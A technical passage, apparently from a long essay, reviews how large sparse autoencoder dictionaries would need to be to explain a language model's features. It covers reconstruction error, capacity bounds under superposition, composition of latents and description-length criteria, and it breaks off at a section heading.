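Consider an SAE that represents its own features perfectly and misses a fraction f of the variance because it lacks the rarer ones. Suppose that the learned and missing parts are uncorrelated and that both are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the error is then f times the activation. This prediction removes a fraction f of the error, leaving a nonlinear error of

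f(1 − f)

All of this nonlinear error comes from missing features. As the dictionary grows, the total error falls from 0.311 to 0.219. The linear part halves, from 0.097 to 0.048, but the nonlinear part falls by only a fifth, from 0.214 to 0.171. The predictable share of the error also falls, as it does in real SAEs.

The even spread is unrealistic, and under it less than half of the error is linearly predictable, whereas half was observed in the 16,384-latent SAE. An uneven spread can raise the predictable share. Suppose 30% of the variance lies in directions where the SAE misses 80% of it, and the rest in directions where it misses 10%. The total error is then 0.31 of the variance, of which 0.20 is linear and 0.11 nonlinear. If a larger dictionary reduces the missed shares to 55% and 8%, the total falls to 0.22, the linear part halves to 0.10 and the nonlinear part is 0.13. The nonlinear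 error has barely changed, although this SAE has no dense component and makes no mistakes.

I chose these numbers to show that the pattern is possible, not from measurements. But Engels and colleagues saw a related effect in a simulation. They generated activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with power-law frequencies and about 100 features active at a time. They then removed some features to simulate an SAE's error. Without added noise, the apparent nonlinear error rose above zero and then fell as they removed more features, as f(1 − f) does.

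They regard random directions as a poor model of real activations, and their test with SAE latents behaved as they expected. Which test is more relevant depends on how the missing features are arranged. The split can separate these features from the SAE's own mistakes if they mostly have dimensions to themselves, but not if millions of them overlap with learned features in a few thousand dimensions.

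The predictable length of the error needs a different explanation. Engels and colleagues point out that the squared length is easy to predict if the missing features have nearly perpendicular directions. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths 2 and 3, the squared error is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A linear probe equal to twice the first direction plus three times the second gives these values.

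This explanation fails for very rare features that occur independently and have random directions, because there are too many of them for one probe to track. With 100 features active per token in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the best linear probe could predict only about 4% of the variation in the number of missing features if each feature occurred on one token in 1,000, and 0.04% if each occurred on one in 100,000. The observed figures of 70–95% therefore rule out a long tail of this simple kind.

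Real features don't occur independently, though. A passage about medieval law or marine biology may contain dozens of features that the SAE lacks. A probe could detect the topic, or a general property such as "technical text", and predict a large error without detecting any individual missing feature. Larger SAEs would also have large errors on the same passages if they still lacked most of those features. In the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with a million latents has about 70% of the error of one with 16,384, so it must still miss much of what the smaller one misses.

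Error can therefore be predictable even if there is a long tail of rare features, and with such a tail we would expect the steady fall in linear error. We can't use the regressions to work out how many features are missing, because a thousand common features and a billion rare ones can account for the same variance.

Evidence from specialised SAEs supports the idea that linear error contains unlearned features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B left a smaller error than general SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. This makes sense if specialisation let them learn medical features that the general SAEs missed. But the f(1 − f) calculation also predicts that a smaller error will be less predictable, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the error is of a different kind.

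### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

If the error were mostly noise, replacing activations with their reconstructions might affect the model about as much as adding random noise of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024). He replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original activation. He measured the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

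In every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Two activations with the same reconstruction error can therefore have very different effects on the model, and Gurnee worried that training SAEs to minimise that error was failing to preserve what the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Most of each random error therefore lay in directions that the model seldom uses. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the error's direction. They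 also tried differences between two real activations.

With these comparisons, the effect of SAE errors no longer looked extreme. In layer 6, it was nearly the same as that of the new random errors, but any remaining gap varied considerably across layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates these results.

In the corrected comparison, an SAE error affects GPT-2 about as much as the difference between two real activations does, and more than noise spread evenly over all directions. If features are directions, that difference is a combination of features, some added and some removed. Evenly spread noise is therefore unlikely to make up most of the error. Noise with the same covariance as the activations would pass this test, so the result doesn't rule out noise in general.

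Reconstructions also resemble real activations in how the model responds to them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved GPT-2's activations towards various targets in small steps and recorded when the model's response changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random ones. According to the paper, the response to reconstructions was slightly weaker because reconstruction loses information.

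### Features that aren't rare enough

SAEs can also have trouble with very common features. A feature present on 40% of tokens would take up one of the k active latents on every one of them, even where it is weak and contributes little to the reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found latents for a token's position in the text that fired on 35–40% of tokens. These latents looked as if they should have fired on even more, and TopK was probably cutting off their lower values. If so, those values would be part of the error, and adding latents without raising k wouldn't recover them.

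*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested whether such frequently active latents are only a side effect of training. The researchers removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's layer-25 activations that lay in the directions of these latents, then trained a new SAE on what remained. This SAE had far fewer frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. So the activations contain structure present on a large share of tokens, although the experiment doesn't measure how much of it ends up in the error.

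Theoretical work gives similar reasons to expect it there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that an SAE may represent features too weakly or lose them altogether if they aren't sparse enough. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while all the dictionary's latents are off. If a missing feature occurs only together with a learned one, as "labrador" does with "dog", the optimal dictionary must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent. It then reconstructs other dogs with a slight labrador component. The missing feature has caused an error in a learned latent, so the line between unlearned features and introduced error isn't always clear.

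Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component alongside the sparse dictionary to handle structure that SAEs seem unable to learn. This could lower the error without millions of extra latents, but someone would still have to interpret the dense component.

### Is all of the error worth explaining?

Some of the variance that SAEs miss may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model had no detectable effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents on this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

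*ScopeSAE* (2026) deliberately leaves out the part of each activation that doesn't help to predict the next token. With 64 latents active, its normalized error is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE. Yet the language model predicts the next token better with these reconstructions than with the original activations. The paper therefore treats the higher error as a consequence of the method rather than a sign of poor reconstruction.

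That is reasonable if the aim is to find features useful for prediction. It is less reassuring if the aim is to explain the original model, including its mistakes, because a model that predicts better than the original no longer behaves like it. Measured by KL divergence, ScopeSAE's reconstructions change the model's output more than four times as much as TopK's do.

Error can also matter for reasons that aren't visible in a single layer. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma 2 2B matches a verb to its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the SAE errors from the set of components responsible for this task left the model unable to do it. Restoring a small group of latents in later layers brought the ability back completely.

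The researchers suggest that the errors may contain unfinished versions of features that the model builds over several layers. An SAE at one layer might not detect these as features, however large its dictionary. Alternatively, reconstructions without the errors may be unusual enough to make later layers malfunction. The researchers tried to test the first idea with a dictionary that covers several layers, but did not manage to train the kind they needed.

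## How many features a network can hold

A trained network can have only a finite number of features, because it has a fixed number of weights and a computer stores each activation to limited precision. A known limit on that number matters for dictionary size only if it is low enough for a dictionary to reach.

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity. The number of features that a layer can represent and the number that a simple readout can recover both grow exponentially with the layer's width if few features are active at once. The number of new features that a network can compute may grow only about as fast as the square of its width. The dictionary size N is separate from all of these, because the researcher chooses it. An SAE for a layer with a thousand features can have a million latents, and the surplus latents will split features, combine them,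 duplicate them or die.

Storage space does not seriously limit the number of features. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, which hold at most 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. If features are simply on or off, recording which 100 are active takes about 2,500 bits for a billion features and about 3,500 for a trillion. With 100 active, the activation would run out of bits only at around 10^199 features.

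A bit-counting argument allows any code, even one that is hard to use. The linear representation hypothesis is stricter because it requires an activation to be a sum of feature directions.

### Representing features and reading them out

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the requirement just described. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe, a second direction whose inner product with the activation approximates the feature's strength. Researchers have often treated the two claims as equivalent.

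Suppose a layer has D dimensions and M features, at most k of which are active at once. The first theorem, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing, covers linear representation with any method of readout. It shows that a suitable choice of directions allows exact recovery of every combination of k features if D is at least a constant times

k log(M/k)

Of all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the activation, the recovery method picks the one with the smallest total strength. This is not a linear readout, because the method has to solve for all the features jointly.

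The other two theorems are new and cover linear readout. They assume that strengths lie between −1 and 1, and they require every probe to be accurate to within ε for every allowed combination. A width proportional to

k² log M

is enough, and a width proportional to

(k² / log k) log(M/k)

is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The lower bound also requires ε to be greater than k^1.5 √(5/M), which is a weak condition when features are numerous.

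Linear readout is harder because interference adds up. If each active feature can shift a probe's reading by as much as μ, then k of them can shift it by kμ when all the shifts are in the same direction. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k. Random directions in D dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√D, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. A nonlinear method can avoid much of this increase because it can account for the interference after identifying the active features.

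The proof of the lower bound has to show that no arrangement does better, even when a feature's probe can differ from its direction. Garg and colleagues consider the M × M table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Ideally, the table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A table close to this ideal must have high rank, but a layer with D dimensions can only produce a table of rank D or less. So if D is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and activating those k features together changes the probe's reading by more than ε.

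A feature's direction and its probe can be almost perpendicular, and two features can be read separately even if their directions are nearly parallel. Each probe only needs to have a dot product close to zero with the other features' directions. This geometry requires long vectors, so it disappears if all directions and probes have a length close to 1. Still, two latents with similar decoder directions may not be duplicates.

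### A billion features, 100 at a time

The formulas are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a layer has a billion features, 100 of which are active at strength 1, and a probe must have an error below 0.5 so that a reader can tell "on" from "off". The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound works if D is at least

4k² ln M / ε²

This gives 3.3 million dimensions, hundreds of times more than a language model has at one layer.

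That guarantee covers even the worst combination of features. In 4,096 dimensions, the 100 features out of a billion that overlap most with a given probe would each shift its reading by about 0.08. If exactly those 100 were active, the probe would read about 8 for a feature that was absent. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce this combination.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. The active features are fixed without regard to the directions, which are random, and all the readings must be accurate with high probability. Interference then mostly cancels and grows as √k instead of k, so the required width is proportional to k. Without other noise, the condition is

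D ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2M / δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The table uses ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%.

| Type of readout | 10 active out of a billion | 100 active out of a billion | 100 active out of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every combination (times an unstated constant) | 180 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| Linear, typical combination | 2,100 | 20,800 | 26,300 |
| Linear, every combination | 33,000 | 3.3 million | 4.4 million |

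The widths in the two linear rows are sufficient, but smaller widths may also work. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, Vompa found that a slightly less conservative version of the typical-case formula closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold raises the required width by less than half, while increasing the number active at once tenfold raises it by a factor of about nine to 100. These theorems therefore limit how many features can be active together much more than how many a layer can represent in total.

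Llama 3 8B has too few dimensions for the typical-case guarantee with 100 active features. By the formula, its 4,096 dimensions are enough for a billion features only if at most 19 are active. With 100 active, interference shifts a typical probe's reading by about 0.16, and about 700,000 of a billion probes would read above 0.5 for features that were absent. Arranging the directions better wouldn't help much if each feature's probe is its own direction. A bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that when features far outnumber dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between directions of equal length can't fall much below 1/√D.

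A language model may not need to read all its features accurately at once. Each neuron in the next layer combines a limited set of features, and related features can support each other instead of interfering at random. Still, the calculation makes it unlikely that linear probes could read all of a billion independent features without mistakes from a layer of this width, if 100 equally strong features were active on each token.

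The same limit applies to SAEs. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe barely increases the number of readable features, and an ordinary SAE encoder is a set of such probes. Vompa points out that transformers can perform nonlinear recovery over several steps, so a model could in principle pack features too densely for an SAE's encoder to separate, however many latents the SAE has. There is little sign of this in practice so far. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced an SAE's encoder with a slower search, the error fell by only 3–5%, although that SAE had learned its directions with an ordinary encoder.

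### Computing with features

A network also has to compute its features from the text. For example, "capital of France" might be a feature that is present when both "capital city" and "France" are. Shi and colleagues describe a bound that Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 for such computations.

In the simplest version, a network receives on-or-off features, two of which are present. It must produce M new features, each present when a particular pair of the original features is present. The weights must specify which output belongs to which pair. There are M! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × M ways to match M outputs to M pairs, so a network design that can be set up for any of them needs roughly log₂(M!) bits of weights, which grows as M log M. This holds even if the network may get a fixed fraction of the pairs wrong, as long as that fraction is below half.

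Suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, each with W × W weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The bound then says that M can be at most of the order of

W² / log W

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. Doubling the width therefore lets a network compute somewhat less than four times as many features, but it squares the number of features that a layer can represent when the number active at once is fixed.

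For a width of 4,096, W²/log W is about 2 million, but the bound leaves out a constant and a real model has many layers. Counting the bits in a whole model gives a more useful figure. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each, which is enough to specify about 4 billion arbitrary pairs. If training effectively uses only two bits per parameter, the number falls to about 580 million. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could specify about 47 billion pairs.

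These figures are in the same range as the earlier estimates from training text, which put the end of the tail at about 230 million features for α = 0.5 and 16 billion for α = 0.07. With α = 0.07, an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore run out of weights to store features before it runs out of training examples to learn them from.

However, the bound applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs, not to a single network whose features follow a rule. Shi and colleagues give the example of a network that makes *every* pair of its input features readable. Its weights don't need to store a list of pairs. A million input features have about 500 billion pairs. According to Hänni and colleagues (2024), such a network needs a width of only about the square root of the number of input features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors can be huge, though. One version of the construction,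 which gives each input feature its own neuron, has a factor of (log₂ d)⁸ for d input features, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million of them.

Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make all pairs approximately readable. A probe can find "capital city and France" in a random network even though the network doesn't use it. The number of properties readable from a layer may therefore be far larger than the number of features the network uses. If a dictionary has to cover every readable combination, its size depends more on the number of possible combinations than on what the network has learned.

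### Which features a network keeps

Training may leave out features that a network has room for. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies when this happens in the toy network from Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses a list of M feature strengths into D dimensions, then approximates the original list using a linear map, an offset and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighting all features equally.

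One set of experiments used 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active on each input. Although the features were interchangeable, narrow networks gave some of them directions of substantial length and effectively dropped the rest, whose directions had almost zero length. Wider networks dropped fewer, and those with 350 or more dimensions represented all 10,000.

The division results from a trade-off. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever the feature is present, however wide the network is, while the interference caused by keeping it shrinks as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues estimate that these two effects balance at a width proportional to k log(M/k), the same expression as in the first theorem above, where k is the average number of active features. For 100 active features out of a billion, this gives 1,600, again times an unstated constant, so a layer with 4,096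 dimensions might have room for all billion features if they were equally common and independent.

When features differ in frequency, the rarest are the last to get directions, and a network must be wider to represent them all. Representing a rare feature helps only on the few inputs where it is present, while interference can affect it on all the others. More common features also get a larger share of the dimensions and have less interference.

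Guo and colleagues used power-law feature frequencies with an exponent equal to 1 + α. They found a clear cutoff between kept and dropped features only for exponents up to about 1, the value for Zipf's law. At an exponent of 2, the lengths of the feature directions changed smoothly with rank, even in narrow networks. The frequency and coverage measurements for language models suggest an α between 0 and about 0.2, which puts the exponent between 1 and 1.2, at the edge of the range with a clear cutoff. If language models behave like this toy network, the lengths of their feature directions may decrease gradually, and any count of represented features would depend on how short a direction the researcher was willing to include.

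The toy network differs from a language model in two ways that could matter for rare features. It trains on fresh examples at every step, up to 300 million in total in the experiments with 10,000 features, so it rarely runs short, whereas a language model's training data may contain some features only a handful of times. All features are also equally important in the toy network, while in a language model some rare features, such as the name of an uncommon disease, could greatly improve predictions whenever they occur.

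How many features a network handles also depends on how training measures error. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread the error almost evenly across the features. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models minimise a different loss, so neither result directly shows what they do with rare features.

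### Correlated features share space

Features in text are not independent, which changes how a network stores the rare ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles as features, excluding very common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of toy network to compress these inputs.

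One test measured how well a decoder could recover each word from a network with 800 dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The threshold for passing was 0.5. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with the help of the ReLU, which removes interference. The network can thus store over five times as many words as it has dimensions. The other 5,405 words, more than half the vocabulary, presumably passed neither way.

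A network can recover some rare words only when they appear with other words. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were too rare to get nearly independent dimensions, and the network could hardly recover any of them from an input containing that word alone. In real text, they scored above 0.5. The other words in the passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it, because their directions overlapped with its direction. The ReLU and a negative offset helped prevent false positives in similar passages without the word.

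Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It saves space, because the network can represent words that often appear together without giving each its own dimension. It was more common in networks with few dimensions and in those trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In wider networks, the directions for the names of the months were closer to perpendicular, while Roman numerals still shared theirs.

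It also makes features harder to count. The network can reconstruct "Beatles" in a passage about the band but not in an unexpected place, so the word is only partly a separate feature. Vompa gives the similar example of "Christmas in July". Overlap with December helps a network recover "Christmas" in the usual contexts, but not in this one. An SAE trained on ordinary text would mostly encounter the usual contexts, where a latent for "Beatles" could look reliable even if the network barely distinguishes the word from its surroundings.

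### A tail in language and a tail in a network

The number of features in language may be unlimited, because people keep naming new businesses, drugs and children. An infinite tail of rare features is mathematically possible for any α above zero.

A finished network can't have a separate feature for every rare concept in language. For example, a café that opens after training has no feature of its own in the model. If a prompt describes the café, the model can still answer questions about it by combining features it already has. An SAE trained on enough text about the café could learn a latent for that combination. Its dictionary would then include a rare concept that has no feature of its own in the model.

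The tail should end at rarer features in larger models, which have more weights and are usually trained on more text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, rough limits based on weights and training text range from a few hundred million to several billion features. These are tens to hundreds of times the number of alive latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. Across the dictionary sizes researchers have trained, a tail that ends this far out would look much the same as one that never ends.

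A dictionary would have a better chance of capturing every feature in a small model. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, enough to specify roughly 80 million arbitrary pairs at 16 bits per parameter, or 11 million at two bits. Researchers have already trained dictionaries with more than 11 million latents on much larger models.

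## What a complete explanation would require

A dictionary with one latent for every rare concept might need billions of entries, even for a modest-sized model, but a rare concept may not need its own latent. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The size of an explanation built from such combinations would depend on the number of reusable latents rather than the number of concepts.

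### Naming concepts by combination

A set of 1,000 latents has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. The table shows the smallest dictionary that could represent each of a billion concepts with a different combination of latents.

| Latents used for each concept | Smallest dictionary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 44,722 |
| 3 | 1,819 |
| 4 | 396 |

Real dictionaries can't come close to these sizes, because most combinations of latents don't correspond to any concept. For example, no concept combines Python syntax, prime ministers and freshwater fish. Other combinations are ambiguous. Even Templeton and colleagues' example is slightly ambiguous, because Buffalo is also a large city in New York state that isn't its capital. If one activation summarises a whole scene, a red square beside a blue circle may activate the same four latents as a blue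 square beside a red circle. Distinguishing the two scenes requires more latents that link each colour to a shape.

A reader must also be able to work out what a combination of latents means from its parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call this independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to study combinations one by one, and 11.7 million alive latents form about 70 trillion pairs.

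Composition helps least with arbitrary facts. Latents for a person, a month and a day can together express that someone was born on 14 June, but nothing about the three implies that they belong together, so the model must store the link. Storing a million arbitrary birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits, whatever latents a researcher chooses. The same limit applies to memorised phone numbers and passages of random characters, though the number of bits differs.

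Explaining an activation at one layer may not require a latent for each birthday, but a complete explanation of the model would still have to include the birthdays somewhere, perhaps in its account of the weights. Composition can therefore shrink the dictionary more than it shrinks the whole explanation.

### Fewer entries or fewer active at once

A smaller dictionary usually needs more active latents per token, so training for sparsity favors a larger one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* analyzes the case where the encoder is ideal and dictionary size is unlimited. Because a single latent pointing straight at an activation needs less total activity than two that reconstruct it together, one optimal dictionary has a latent for every activation in the training data.

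A smaller dictionary can be equally good if many activations lie on the same ray from the learned offset b, because those activations can share a latent. When William Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm.

The paper also derives when extra latents stop helping. If an activation's reconstruction error has length r, a new latent that points along this error with a small activity ε reduces the squared error by about 2εr and adds λε to the sparsity penalty. The latent lowers the loss only if r is greater than λ/2, so once training has settled and every error is shorter than that, no further latent helps. Any finite set of activations therefore has a finite best dictionary size, but that size depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and a single unusual activation can justify another latent.

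Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study how far a dictionary can shrink. They assume that the model has M features, which they call atomic, and that no input needs more than K of them. Their theorem compares this set of features with other dictionaries under three conditions:

- Each dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly.
- The directions in each dictionary are well behaved, which means that no combination of up to twice as many entries as one input may use comes close to cancelling out.
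- Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

Under these conditions, a dictionary with even one entry fewer than M must use at least 2K entries on some input. A larger dictionary can't use fewer than K entries on every input.

For example, suppose a model has five features in four dimensions, with at most two active at once. Four of them point along the axes, and the fifth points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A dictionary without the fifth feature can reconstruct every activation, but some take more entries. If the fifth feature has strength 2 and the first has strength 1, the activation is (2, 1, 1, 1), which takes all four remaining entries instead of two. According to the theorem, no other well-behaved set of four entries could reconstruct every activation using at most three at a time.

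The proof links each feature to the entries that the competing dictionary uses to reconstruct it. If that dictionary always uses fewer than 2K entries, each feature can be paired with a different linked entry, so the dictionary must have at least M entries.

Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

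The theorem is less informative about the average effect of leaving out rare features, because it concerns the worst input. If the fifth feature in the example occurs on one token in a million, removing it raises the average number of active entries by at most three millionths. Real data also don't meet the theorem's conditions. SAEs for language models leave a substantial error, and no finite collection of text can satisfy the third condition when K is 2 or more, since a finite set of points always fits on a finite number of lines.

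A second theorem guarantees that dictionaries too small to hold every feature still recover the most common ones, but the guarantee is weak for heavy tails. At α = 0.2, the number of features it covers grows only as the sixth root of dictionary size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary 64 times larger. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two text embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.

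As the dictionary grew, some general latents disappeared and then returned. One that detected words starting with "a" became less accurate at intermediate sizes and recovered at the largest. But the larger SAEs also had more active latents (a higher k). When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same k, the dip in accuracy disappeared, so setting k too low may cause much of the splitting that researchers have attributed to dictionary size.

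These results suggest that many common latents are stable. They don't show that the embedding models have a definite total number of features, or that the rare latents would be equally stable.

### Choosing a size by description length

If a large dictionary and a long list of active latents both make an explanation worse, a common unit would help compare them. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure both in bits, by imagining that activations are sent as the SAE's active latents along with its decoder. By this measure, the best SAE needs the fewest bits while keeping the error within a chosen tolerance.

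Each active latent needs log₂ N bits to say which of the N latents it is, and B bits for its strength. The description of one activation therefore takes at most about

k (B + log₂ N)

bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active latents and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ N instead of adding them. Their formula gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin. The comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

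The criterion can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active latents on average. The number of bits needed to record which latents are active depends on how often A and B occur together:

| Tokens with both features | Two latents | Three latents |
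|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

A latent for the combination is worth adding only in the second case. This matches the intuition that a separate entry is more justified for "New York City" than for "red and Tuesday".

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes to the same error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and found a finite best size. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that occur in several digits. Wider SAEs had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset, and narrower ones had latents for small fragments.

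It is much less clear whether the criterion would pick a usable size for a large language model. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 allows a rough calculation. The table keeps the error at 0.299, the law's prediction for 16.8 million latents with 32 active, and again uses 7 bits for each strength.

| Latents | Active latents needed | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 272 | 6,500 |
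| 1.05 million | 83 | 2,200 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 990 |
| 1.07 billion | 14 | 510 |

The description keeps getting shorter as the dictionary grows. At 16.8 million latents, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the description if k, the number of active latents, can fall by more than about 3%. Under the law, k falls by about 16%. The formula would put the shortest description at around 10²⁷ latents. That extrapolation is far too large to believe, but it suggests that minimizing description length would not limit the size of any dictionary that researchers could train.

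One reason is that the formula leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count its bits because the sender transmits it only once, however many activations follow. But a latent with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each adds 65,536 bits to the decoder. If it saves 30 bits each time it is active, it must be active about 2,200 times to save as many bits as it adds. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would then be worth including only if the explanation covers at least 2.2 trillion tokens. Counting the decoder's bits does give a finite best dictionary size, but that size depends on how much text the explanation has to cover.

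*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a similar penalty in training. The training objective adds each dictionary entry's highest activity anywhere in the data, so only an unused entry adds no penalty.

Grouping latents into blocks could also shorten descriptions. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a sender identifies a block once and then gives several strengths within it. On activations from the image model DINOv3, the list of active entries was the largest part of the description, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size tested. Blocks would suit continuous features, which otherwise take up many separate latents.

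### Familiar parts in new combinations

Composition can replace dedicated latents only if a dictionary still works on new combinations of familiar features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 known features in a smaller number of dimensions, leaving some combinations out of the training data. With three features, for instance, an SAE might be trained on examples that combine features 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3.

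An SAE can do well in training without separating feature 1 from feature 2, because in this example feature 1 never occurs there without feature 2. Testing the SAE on feature 1 without feature 2 reveals this failure. To measure it, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the SAE's latents to detect whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5 in strength, then tested the classifier on the combinations missing from training. Overall, SAEs did no better than a classifier trained directly on the activations.

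The researchers compared SAEs with sparse coding, which has no trained encoder. For each activation, an algorithm called FISTA starts with all feature strengths at zero and repeatedly adjusts them until the dictionary fits the activation well with little total activity. Given the true feature directions, it reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size, so the activations contained the information needed to separate the features.

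In practice, nobody knows the true directions. When the researchers ran FISTA with the directions an SAE learned, the results barely improved, so the main problem was the dictionary, not the encoder. They also learned a dictionary with FISTA in the training loop. With up to 500 features, this method beat the classifier on raw activations, 92% to 83%. With more features, it also learned poor directions and did worse than the classifier. At 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

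More data helped the FISTA method in a test with 100 features, but it did not close the gap for SAEs. Per-example sparse coding therefore handles new combinations well if it has a good dictionary, but a good dictionary is harder to learn when researchers want a very large one.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text classification tasks using Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 16,384 entries. Average accuracy was 95.8% for the FISTA method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. None of these tasks tests new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

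Relationships between latents appear to change on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that every pair of latents in an ideal dictionary must satisfy. In a GPT-2 SAE trained on English web text, none of about 14 million pairs violated these conditions on similar text, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a particular grammatical latent was, so it no longer picked out anything specific.

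Individual latents can transfer much better than this. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text, yet many of their latents also respond to images of the things they represent. Templeton and colleagues regard this as a hopeful sign for safety work, which needs explanations that hold outside the training data. But a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge can respond to photographs of the bridge even if the SAE fails to separate features that always occurred together in its training text.

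### Three standards of completeness

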